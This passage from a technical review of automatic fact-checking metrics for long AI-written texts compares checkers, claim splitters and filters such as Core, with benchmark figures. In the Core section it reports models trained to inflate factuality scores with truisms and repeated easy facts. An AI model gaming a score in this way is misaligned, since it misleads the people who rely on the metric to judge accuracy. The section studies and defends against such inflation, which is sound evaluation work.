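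The checker's verdict is right, but its reasoning is poor. It rejected the claim because growth was uneven, although "27% annually" could also mean an average. Average growth on these figures was about 37% a year, so the claim is false on either reading, but the same reasoning would have rejected a correct claim of 37%. Changing a verdict from "not enough evidence" to "refuted" doesn't affect a precision score, since both count as unsupported. Reading full pages instead of snippets changes the score only when the pages contain support that the snippets lacked or show that apparent support was misleading.

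### Comparisons with human labels

Wan and colleagues built FaStfact-Bench to compare the systems, using human labels for 400 long answers by four models. They ran every system with the same underlying model. The score combines precision with a penalty for having more or fewer supported claims than expected from the human claim list.

| System | Score | Average error in the number of claims | Tokens per answer |
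|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.792 | | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 3.4 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 | 22,848 |
| ExpertQA (FActScore's method with Google Search) | 0.919 | 21.3 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 9.1 | 4,480 |

(Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

FaStfact comes closest to the human score at about a ninth of SAFE's cost. But the test is biased toward it, because the annotators made the human labels by correcting FaStfact's output. In an average answer, they left 14.8 of FaStfact's claims unchanged, reworded 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. If they had started from VeriScore's claims, they would probably have ended up with a different list, and VeriScore would have done better.

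FaStfact's gap of 0.012 is also an average of larger errors that cancel out. On biographies its score was 0.677 and the humans' was 0.522, while on a set of open-ended questions and essays its score was 0.774 and the humans' was 0.889. The model's memory is least likely to be reliable on biographies, so checking from memory may explain the high score there, but Wan and colleagues did not test this.

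In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark to score systems by sentence. They traced the human-labeled claims back to 5,020 sentences and added two sets of scientific texts. The overall score is coverage multiplied by balanced accuracy. Coverage is the share of sentences for which a system gives a verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that the system accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects, so random guessing would get 50%. The table shows averages over all the texts, in percent. VeriFastScore used its own trained model, and the other systems used GPT-4o-mini.

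| System | Coverage | Balanced accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| VeriFastScore | 87.9 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| VeriScore | 73.5 | 64.5 | 47.4 |
| FaStfact | 44.1 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9 | 64.8 | 52.4 |

SAFE gave a verdict on nearly every sentence, but its verdicts were hardly better than chance. Wang and colleagues may have tested a reduced version of SAFE, since they count 94 searches for the 94 claims in an average answer, which is one search per claim instead of five.

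FaStfact ranked first in its own paper but last in this comparison, partly because of how Wang and colleagues measured coverage. They matched each claim to a sentence by similarity of meaning and ignored claims below a cutoff, so a heavily reworded claim could leave its sentence uncovered. The underlying model also mattered, as FaStfact's coverage rose from 44% to 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

ElementCheck keeps sentences whole, which avoids the matching problem. It maps the people, things and dates in a sentence and the links between them. If the map is simple, it checks the whole sentence at once. If the chain of links is long or the sentence contains unconnected parts, it checks the links one by one and runs a new search for any that remain unsettled. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStfact all covered, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and VeriScore's was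 74.4%, not a significant difference. ElementCheck was better at separating refuted sentences from those that merely lacked evidence, but a precision score doesn't use that distinction.

### Snippets and technical claims

LongFact has become too easy for recent models. Fan and colleagues, citing OpenAI, put the hallucination rate of the GPT-5 models on LongFact at about 1%, even without web access. The checkers above make mistakes on far more than 1% of claims, so LongFact, like FActScore, can hardly rank such models.

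Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult. It has 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding, and models must cite sources and answer follow-up questions in each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested, had a hallucination rate of 30% with web search and 60% without. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support it, so some claims counted as hallucinations may be true.

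On technical subjects, the evidence that settles a claim may be in a table, a footnote or the middle of a PDF, where a search snippet is unlikely to show it. The checker may then reject a true claim because the search missed the supporting passage, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it. One of Fan and colleagues' examples is a claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and is cited correctly, but it requires answers that do not change over time. A search that confirmed only the paper and its topic would make the claim look correct.

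Some nontechnical claims are also hard to check. One example from Song and colleagues is that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore marked this claim as unsupported because no search snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. The researchers searched extensively themselves and found no evidence for or against the claim.

HalluHard's judge, the program that checks the claims, fetches sources in full. It runs up to five searches for each claim and stops when a model finds the evidence sufficient. After each search, it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF and keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, about 1,500 words at most. The judge checks separately whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web.

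Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with two postgraduates on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often the verdicts matched. "OpenAI with web search" is an OpenAI model that runs its own searches.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it back the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One human and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE and the humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |
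| OpenAI with web search and the humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge and the humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three judges agreed with the humans at least as often as the humans agreed with each other on whether a source exists. They fell below that level on whether the source supports the claim, which requires reading the source. HalluHard's judge did 6.1 points better than SAFE on this second question, but that is a difference of only about seven claims, and claims from the same answer tend to be alike. The test is too small to show how large the advantage is. HalluHard's judge also cost about a third as much as OpenAI's model and took about as long.

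Longer evidence does not always help. Wang and colleagues ran ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini on ten snippets, twenty snippets, and passages from five full web pages. The checker rejected 16% of the unsupported sentences with ten snippets, 11% with twenty, and 9% with full pages. They think the decline came from irrelevant material in the extra text. Overall accuracy with ten snippets was 79%, slightly worse than accepting every sentence, since about 80% of the sentences were supported.

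A second search for the parts of a sentence that the first had left unsettled helped much more. It raised the share of unsupported sentences that the checker rejected from 16% to 52% with ten snippets, and from 9% to 41% with full pages. HalluHard's judge also searches again when it lacks enough evidence, and it uses a newer model that reasons before answering. Its better results may be due as much to these features as to its use of full text, but no experiment has varied these three factors separately.

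### Research reports: DeepFact

Checkers built for general answers do much worse on AI-written research reports. The evidence comes from DeepFact, a test set that Huang and colleagues built in 2026 from whole sentences in such reports.

Huang and colleagues' specialists, working alone, had judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so the researchers had them settle disagreements with an AI checker instead, a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. The experts' first verdicts served as provisional labels. The checker judged the same claims and had to submit evidence wherever it disagreed with a label. An expert then compared the two arguments and changed the label if the checker's was stronger. Over three rounds, each with a stronger checker, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

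On the hidden claims, the AI's argument led the experts to correct a wrong verdict in 22.4% of cases and to abandon a right one in only 2.8%, so they did not simply defer to it. But in 11.2% of cases the expert and the AI were both wrong, and none of those errors was corrected, because the procedure relies on disagreement to find mistakes.

The finished set has 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert work. Huang and colleagues tested the checkers on 621 of the claims. Every system in the table used GPT-4.1 except in the last row. The third column gives the share of the claims a checker accepted that were supported, which is different from factual precision.

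| Checker | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were supported | Supported claims that it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
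| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have beaten VeriScore, FactCheck-GPT, SAFE and FIRE. These four systems work from snippets, and Huang and colleagues explain that they tend to label a claim "unsupported" when the search fails. Evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread over a whole paper, and no single sentence confirms it.

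The researchers also adapted GPT Researcher, an AI research assistant, for checking claims, and it has the opposite fault. It accepted almost every supported claim, but on these figures it also accepted roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones. They say that such systems accept a source as good enough if it is on the right topic.

Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context and searches for relevant documents. It summarizes the documents, generates detailed follow-up questions about each one, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient.

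These error rates would distort the score of the sea-wall report, in which 190 of 200 claims are supported. From the table, SAFE accepts 40.6% of supported claims and about a fifth of unsupported ones. It would accept about 77 of the 190 and 2 of the other ten, giving the report a score of about 40% instead of 95%. DeepFact-Eval would give it about 85% at a cost of $232. Checking ten claims at a time would cost $42 and give a similar score, about 87%, but in this mode DeepFact-Eval accepts about 40% of unsupported claims, compared with a little over 20% when it checks claims singly.

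SAFE may do better on individual claims than these figures suggest, because DeepFact labels whole sentences. If a checker accepts each supported claim with an independent probability of 80%, and a sentence passes only if all four of its claims do, the checker will accept only 41% of supported sentences. SAFE scored the general answers in FaStfact-Bench too high (0.960 against 0.792), but on DeepFact it rejects most of what is supported. Its error therefore changes direction with the kind of text, and a correction factor from one kind of text can't be applied to another.

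The labels may favor DeepFact-Eval. It was the AI checker in the last two rounds of auditing, so some labels are verdicts that it proposed and an expert accepted. The version with GPT-5, which has the highest score, was used in the final round. However, no other system beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

Huang and colleagues also tried DeepFact-Eval on older test sets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it agreed with the published labels 84.6% of the time. They then reviewed the disagreements, concluded that many came from faulty or ambiguous labels, and raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. Because they did not review the agreements, the review could only raise the estimate, and claims that both DeepFact-Eval and the published label got wrong still counted as correct.

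## How the way a text is split changes its score

"Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) use this sentence in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* to show how many ways there are to split one statement. Babbage, who designed early computing machines, was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. The sentence therefore contains two correct descriptions and two errors. Its score depends on how the splitter groups them:

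| Claim list | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a French mathematician; a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| French; a mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| a mathematician; a philosopher; a French food critic | 2 of 3 | 67% |

All three lists cover the whole sentence and add nothing to it, and the checker makes no mistakes on any of them. The scores differ because a claim passes only if every detail in it is right. A correct detail earns no credit if the splitter puts it in the same claim as an error, and two errors in the same claim count as one.

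### The splitter sets the weights

The split also determines how much each sentence counts. Suppose sentence *j* yields *n*ⱼ claims, of which *s*ⱼ are supported, and the whole list has *N* claims. Then

precision = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ / *N* = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) × (*s*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ).

Each sentence adds to the text's score its own score multiplied by its weight. The weight is the sentence's share of all the claims in the list, so a sentence split into more claims counts for more.

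Suppose the text continues, "He was born in London in 1791", which is correct, and the splitter cuts the first sentence into four claims, two of them correct. If it leaves the second sentence whole, the text scores 3/5, or 60%. If it separates the place from the year, the score is 4/6, or 67%. If it also adds the claim "Babbage was born", the score is 5/7, or 71%.

An evaluator could keep each sentence's weight constant by scoring the sentences separately and averaging the results. The Babbage text would then score 75% in all three cases. But a sentence with one date would count as much as a sentence with ten figures, and the Babbage text's first sentence would still score 0%, 50% or 67% depending on its split.

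### Seven splitters on the same biographies

To measure the effect on real texts, Wanner and colleagues ran seven splitters on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, 500 per model. They used the same checker throughout, so any change in the score came from the splitting.

Six of the splitters prompt a language model to break up each sentence, with different instructions and examples. The researchers' own prompt follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts are properties of single things or relations between things. Each claim should therefore state one property or one relation. Another prompt comes from WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia. The seventh splitter, PredPatt, is a program that picks out verbs and the words attached to them from a grammatical analysis of the sentence. A language model then turns these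 fragments into full sentences. The table shows averages over the 12 models.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from their own sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples with another instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
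| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |

PredPatt lowers the average by about ten points, but it splits text badly. It turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The other six averages lie within 2.3 points of each other. The finest and coarsest of these six splitters both give 33.0%, although the finest produces more than twice as many claims. Finer splitting therefore does not consistently raise or lower the score. This fits the Babbage example, where the result depended on which details ended up in the same claim.

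Scores for individual models varied more. Even without PredPatt, the score of Alpaca 13B, a small open model, ranged from 35.1% to 41.1%, and GPT-4's ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%. The choice of splitter also changed some rankings. Alpaca 65B scored 3.3 points higher than InstructGPT with FActScore's prompt but 0.4 points lower with WiCE's. GPT-4 ranked first with every splitter except PredPatt, where it ranked third.

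Using the same splitter for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Switching from FActScore's prompt to PredPatt lowered GPT-4's score by about 20 points but Alpaca 7B's by less than 10. GPT-4's biographies were the longest, and a splitter that works poorly on one model's style will make that model look less accurate than it is.

### DecompScore

Wanner and colleagues argue that FActScore is most trustworthy when the best splitter produces the claims, and they propose DecompScore to find that splitter. DecompScore checks each claim the way FActScore does, but against the sentence that the claim came from. The score is the average number of claims per text that pass, shown in the third column of the table above. "Babbage was French" passes because it is in the sentence, while "Babbage was an engineer" is true but fails because the sentence doesn't mention it.

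The measure counts the claims that follow from their sentences, because a percentage would favor splitters that separate fewer details. WiCE's prompt has the highest percentage, 98.1%, but it often leaves several details in one claim. The count is higher when a splitter separates details and leaves nothing out. It ranged from 20.0 for WiCE's prompt to 42.3 for the researchers' own.

However, a longer list isn't necessarily better. DecompScore doesn't penalize repetition, so a list that repeated "Babbage was a mathematician" fifty times would score 50 on that sentence. It also doesn't set a point at which splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) illustrate this in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* with the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban." It splits naturally into one claim per state, but "At least one state has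 implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists" also follow from it. Adding these two claims would raise DecompScore without helping a fact-checker.

This happens with real splitters. On the sentence about Nash, FActScore's prompt produced a series of claims that each repeated the one before and added a detail. An error early in such a series makes every later claim fail, and a correct detail counts several times. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal DecompScore for a text is hard to determine, and they compared the splitters' output by hand, though only on two sentences. DecompScore helps expose splitters that invent or omit a lot, but it is weak evidence that 42 claims are better than 32.

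The researchers also recommend a filter that removes any claim not supported by the sentence it came from. With FActScore's prompt, the filter raised the average FActScore from 35.3% to 38.0%. ChatGPT's score rose the most, from 52.2% to 59.9%, although the filter removed fewer than 2% of its claims. This is probably because the data included refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which splitters also turn into claims. If the filter removed all the claims from a refusal, that text would drop out of the average. The filter can't restore claims that the splitter missed.

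### Unverifiable, duplicate and missing claims

Wan and colleagues read through the claim list that SAFE produced for one answer of 19 sentences. They judged 39 of its 57 claims to be faulty, or 68%. It is a single answer, but they used it to sort the faults of claim lists into three types:

- Unverifiable claims include opinions, advice and predictions, truisms, and statements too ambiguous to check.
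- Duplicate claims repeat the same information. Some come from one sentence, and others come from different parts of a text, such as the introduction and the summary. A splitter that reads one sentence at a time can't notice that an earlier sentence said the same thing.
- Missing claims are checkable statements that never reach the list. The splitter may overlook them, or a relevance test may discard them.

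Adding claims moves the score toward the share of the added claims that are supported, and removing claims moves it away from the share supported among those removed. The table shows the resulting effect of each fault on the sea-wall report, which has 190 of 200 claims supported, and on a weaker text with 100 of 200 supported.

| Fault in the claim list | Sea-wall report | Weaker text |
|---|---|---|
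| None | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 opinions added, all rejected | 86.4% | 45.5% |
| 20 truisms added, all accepted | 95.5% | 54.5% |
| 20 supported claims listed twice | 95.5% | 54.5% |
| 10 unsupported claims listed twice | 90.5% | 47.6% |
| 20 supported claims missing | 94.4% | 44.4% |
| 5 unsupported claims missing | 97.4% | 51.3% |

Adding claims that fail lowers an accurate text's score a lot, while adding claims that pass barely changes it, because almost all of its claims pass already. Twenty opinions counted as claims lowered the sea-wall report's score by 8.6 points, nearly twice as much as its ten real errors did. Opinions on the claim list therefore distort the scores of the best models most. Ambiguous claims can pass or fail depending on which person or event the search finds.

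Duplicates affect the score because reports repeat their main findings more often than their other claims. If the wrong cost estimate appears in the summary, the body and the conclusion, it counts three times, and the score falls to 190/202, or 94.1%. Some evaluators may want that, since a repeated error misleads more readers, but the score then partly measures how often the report repeats itself.

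Missing claims are the hardest fault to correct for, because nobody has checked them. Wan and colleagues had a language model look for claims that VeriScore had missed in answers by four models. The number of missing claims ranged from 9.5% of the number extracted for DeepSeek-R1's answers to 18.7% for GPT-4o's. If a list scores 95% and the splitter missed claims equal to 18.7% of those extracted, the score of the complete list could be anywhere from 0.95/1.187, or 80.0%, if all the missing claims are false, to (0.95 + 0.187)/1.187, or 95.8%, if they are all true. Checking more claims from the extracted list doesn't narrow this range.

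### Testing the claim list itself

Metropolitansky and Larson tested claim lists more thoroughly, comparing their own splitter, Claimify, with three others on 396 answers by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Their measures included *entailment*, which is whether a claim must be true if its source sentence and the surrounding text are true. They also measured *coverage*, which is whether the list contains all the checkable information in the text and none of the uncheckable information.

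To measure coverage, they had a language model break each sentence into small pieces of information, mark each piece as checkable or not, and check whether the claim list included it. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the two numbers are checkable and "iconic" isn't. A splitter that returned "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" would get credit for finding claims in this sentence, even though it missed both numbers and kept the opinion.

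All four splitters used GPT-4o. One of them, DnD, splits a sentence and adds the missing context in a single prompt.

| Splitter | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable information covered | Uncheckable information kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore rarely includes an opinion, but it omits 44% of the checkable information. SAFE and DnD omit much less but include most of the uncheckable information. By the arithmetic above, the uncheckable claims SAFE includes should lower the scores of accurate texts, while the effect of VeriScore's omissions depends on what it omits. If each piece of information were one claim, a text that scored 95% on VeriScore's list could score anywhere from 53% to 97% on a complete list. The extremes are unlikely, but to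 narrow the range we would need to know whether VeriScore tends to omit claims that are more or less accurate than the ones it keeps.

Wan and colleagues' figures for VeriScore imply far smaller omissions, at most 16% of all claims. The two studies used different texts and counted different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but what share of claims is omitted remains uncertain.

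Claimify does well on all three measures because it works in stages. It removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence, then checks the rest for ambiguity before splitting it into claims. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle the question, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking claims the writer didn't intend, but it means a model isn't penalized for writing ambiguously.

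This evidence has weaknesses because Metropolitansky and Larson were testing their own system and used GPT-4o both to write the claims and to grade them. GPT-4o's entailment verdicts differed from the researchers' own on five of 80 claims. A smaller model trained to judge entailment disagreed with the researchers on 12 of the 80 in its better configuration. Wanner and colleagues had used this smaller model to support DecompScore, so that support is weaker than it looks.

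People also find it hard to say what counts as a factual claim. Three annotators labeled whether each sentence contained one. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the end, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The coverage figures use only the 81% of sentences on which the language model and the annotators agreed, so they leave out many of the hardest cases.

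### Truisms, repetition and Core

The model that writes the text can cause the same faults as the splitter. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden would have perfect factual precision if it wrote "Biden is a human" ten times. Some developers train models to raise their factuality scores, and this training can unintentionally teach them such shortcuts.

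The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write this way. One version produced truisms, such as "Adil Rami can move" about a French footballer. Another repeated an easy fact in different words, as in "Adil Rami plays football. Adil Rami is a professional footballer."

They then built Core, a filter that runs between the splitter and the checker and passes on only claims that are informative and distinct:

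1. A small entailment model tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. The evaluator sets the minimum share of the selected claims that must pass this test.
2. The entailment model compares the claims in pairs. If one claim entails another, Core can keep only one of them.
3. Core weights each claim by how surprising it is. The weight of a claim *c* is −log *P*(*c* | *h*), where *h* is a bland statement that would be true of almost any subject, such as "Adil Rami is a person" or "Adil Rami exists". Core has a list of these and uses the one that makes *c* most likely. A truism is almost certain given one of them, so its weight is near zero.
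4. Core selects the allowed set of claims with the highest total weight. The evaluator checks these claims and calculates precision as usual.

The weights affect how finely Core divides a text. One example in the paper lists the claim that the astronaut Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969, the same claim without the year, the same claim without the year or the mission, and "Michael Collins was a pilot". Each claim entails the next, so Core keeps only the first, which has the highest weight because it is the most specific. If the text had given the wrong year, the full list would score 3 out of 4, but Core's selection would score 0 out of 1. Core prevents weaker versions of a claim from inflating the score, but it also gives no credit for the parts that were right.

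The table shows the scores in percent for biographies, checked with FActScore, and for medical answers, checked with SAFE.

| Texts | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, truisms | Mistral, repetition | GPT-2, truisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, without Core | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| Biographies, with Core | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 0.7 |
| Medical answers, without Core | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 49.5 |
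| Medical answers, with Core | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Without Core, GPT-2's truisms scored far higher on biographies than Mistral's ordinary texts. With Core, Mistral's ordinary texts scored well above the others.

In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and added sentences from the models trained to write truisms or repeat themselves. Adding fewer than ten sentences raised the falsified biographies' FActScore above that of the originals. With Core, the falsified versions never scored higher than the originals.

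These tests show that Core resists the two tricks it was designed to stop. They don't show that its scores for ordinary texts are more accurate, because Jiang and colleagues had no human scores to compare them with. Core is meant to lower these scores somewhat, since ordinary texts contain easy claims too. But the 12-point drop for ordinary medical answers is large, and its cause is unclear. Core may have removed easy claims that were inflating the score, or it may have removed sound ones by mistake. The second possibility is a concern because *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical answers in which both Core and VeriScore often left claims out. Core also relies on entailment models, and its creators say that better ones would make it more accurate. They don't claim that it stops every way of inflating a score. Core's weights also don't measure importance,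 since a surprising claim isn't necessarily important.

### Fitting the size of claims to the checker

If no single way of splitting is correct, an evaluator could choose the one that the checker handles best. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) try this in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They define a claim's *atomicity* as log₂ of the number of facts in it. A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four facts has 2. At −1 the claims are partly trivial, such as "String exists" from "The String is a collection of poetry". (Despite the name, a higher atomicity means a less atomic claim.)

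In one study, researchers repeatedly merged pairs of human-corrected claims from the FActScore study to make larger ones. They measured each checker's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". When the checkers had retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, Inst-LLaMA about claims with two, and a version of the T5 model trained for this task about claims with four. The smallest possible claims are therefore not the best input for every checker.

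Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further, rewarding it whenever a split made the checker more confident. They used confidence because nobody had labeled the newly split claims as true or false, and because it tracked accuracy closely in their data (a correlation of 0.88). On claims with two or four facts, the method raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on PerplexityAI's claims but often fell on ChatGPT's. For ChatGPT's four-fact claims, Llama 3 with retrieved evidence was right 84% of the time when FActScore's prompt split them and 65% of the time with the new method, although its confidence had gone up.

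Lu and colleagues count a claim as true only if the checker accepts every piece of it, so splitting a claim into more pieces leads to more rejections. With four-fact claims, several of the older splitting prompts had exactly the same accuracy, 83.5% on ChatGPT's claims and 39.2% on PerplexityAI's, probably because the checker rejected every claim. If so, the new method made the checker accept more claims, which raised accuracy on PerplexityAI's claims, because most were true, and lowered it on ChatGPT's, because most were false. Lu and colleagues instead think the method did worse on ChatGPT's claims because they were too hard for the checker.

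A more confident checker isn't necessarily more accurate. Splitting a text to suit the checker also produces a different claim list for each checker, so two checkers can give the same text different scores even if neither makes a mistake.

### Repairing faulty splits

Newer language models seem to make fewer splitting mistakes. VetScore, by Kartáč and colleagues, scores AI answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts they cite. Its splitter is also given the earlier text up to the last heading, which helps it replace words like "it" with the right noun. The researchers examined the splits of 120 randomly chosen passages, most about a sentence long, and found problems in 11. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, three were not fully split, two had an unclear reference, and one produced uninformative claims. They found no invented or missing claims.

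Correcting the 11 splits by hand and rerunning the rest of the program changed the scores of those passages by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006. By this measure, splitting mistakes matter much less than the checker's mistakes do in most of the systems described so far.

The finding is limited because the researchers examined their own system on short passages with citations, in a field where they say opinions and uninformative claims are rare. A splitter would have many more chances to go wrong on a chatbot's general advice. The harm weights reduce the effect of trivial claims but don't remove the splitter's influence, because a dosage instruction cut into three claims can still count three times at a high weight.

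Kartáč and colleagues corrected mistakes in some splits and left the other 109 unchanged, so their test measures the effect of those corrections, not of replacing one sound splitter with another. When Wanner and colleagues replaced one sound splitter with another, one model's score varied by six points, even with PredPatt excluded.

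## Claims that lose their context, and whether splitting helps the checker

Suppose a biography of an invented cellist, Tom Hale, says: "He was runner-up for the Marlow Prize in 2012. He won the award in 2014." If the splitter copies the second sentence unchanged, the checker has to guess who "he" is and which award he won. Many men won awards in 2014, so the checker may accept the claim even if Hale never won anything. Replacing "he" with "Tom Hale" helps only if nobody else has that name. If a cyclist called Tom Hale won an award that year, the checker may accept the claim based on the cyclist's page. If the biography had said "two years later" instead of "in 2014", the claim would also be missing its year.

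Decontextualization, the rewriting step that SAFE and VeriScore include, should prevent these mistakes. But adding context can cause mistakes too.

### How much context to add

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The text is about a Swedish footballer, and unless the claim includes that description, a checker could accept it based on evidence about another Ann Jansson. But if a rewriter also added that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF, the checker would have to confirm those details too, and a page that reports the medal but not the birthday would no longer support the claim.

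Added detail can also spread an error. Suppose Hale's biography has ten claims and its only mistake is calling him Canadian, so its precision is 90%. If the rewriter puts "the Canadian cellist Tom Hale" into every claim, all ten contain the mistake and the score falls to 0%. The claim list also no longer shows which statement was wrong.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore define a molecular fact by two criteria. First, the rewritten claim, read alone, must mean what the original meant in its text. Second, among the rewrites that meet the first criterion, it must be the one that the most documents fully support. "Jason Martin, a rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys" if both identify the man, because more documents will mention that he played rugby.

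Nobody can count every supporting document, so their program approximates the criteria with two GPT-4 prompts. The first has the model identify the claim's subject and judge from memory whether several people share that name. If so, the model picks a distinguishing feature, such as profession or birth year. The second prompt has it add that feature to the claim, using the original text. Metropolitansky and Larson object that relying on the model's memory to resolve ambiguity can introduce errors.

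Gunjal and Durrett first tested how often rewriting adds too much, using 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. They compared SAFE's rewriting prompt with a simpler, less restrictive one. One rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, adding the fact that the album was a compilation. For cases like this, a language model wrote an article that supported the rest of the answer but left out the added fact. Gunjal and Durrett flagged a rewrite if the original claim passed when checked against this article but the rewritten claim failed.

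Some of the flagged additions were necessary, such as "In the US" before "All taxes must be paid by April 15". After the researchers set these aside by hand, needless detail remained in 1.7% of SAFE's rewrites and 9.6% of the simpler prompt's. In a biography of 35 claims, that is less than one claim with SAFE's prompt and about three with the simpler one. Not every such rewrite fails in practice, because real sources often mention the extra detail.

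The second experiment used biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A checker compared 726 claims with the Wikipedia pages of the people who shared the name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | Verdicts correct | Correct on supported claims | Correct on unsupported claims | Average words |
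|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting helped, and the simple prompt helped most overall. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, but going by the percentages, there were only 116 of these, so the lead over the simple prompt is six claims. The main evidence for molecular facts comes from 25 claims that the researchers examined by hand. They judged 13 of the molecular rewrites clear and free of needless detail, compared with six of SAFE's and four of the simple prompt's.

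When the claims were left unchanged, 16.2% of all verdicts were wrong because a supported claim matched the pages of several people. Molecular rewriting cut this to 9.2%, but verdicts where a supported claim matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%. Rewriting prevented more mistakes than it caused. However, the checker accepted over 60% of the unsupported claims in every version, so missing context can't be the main reason it accepted them.

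### When missing context changes the verdict

According to Metropolitansky and Larson, people can't reliably tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but it might come from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might then reject the claim after finding that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, although those views don't contradict the original sentence. In contrast, the claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount is clear without the court's name, because only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore count missing context as a fault only if adding it would change the verdict.

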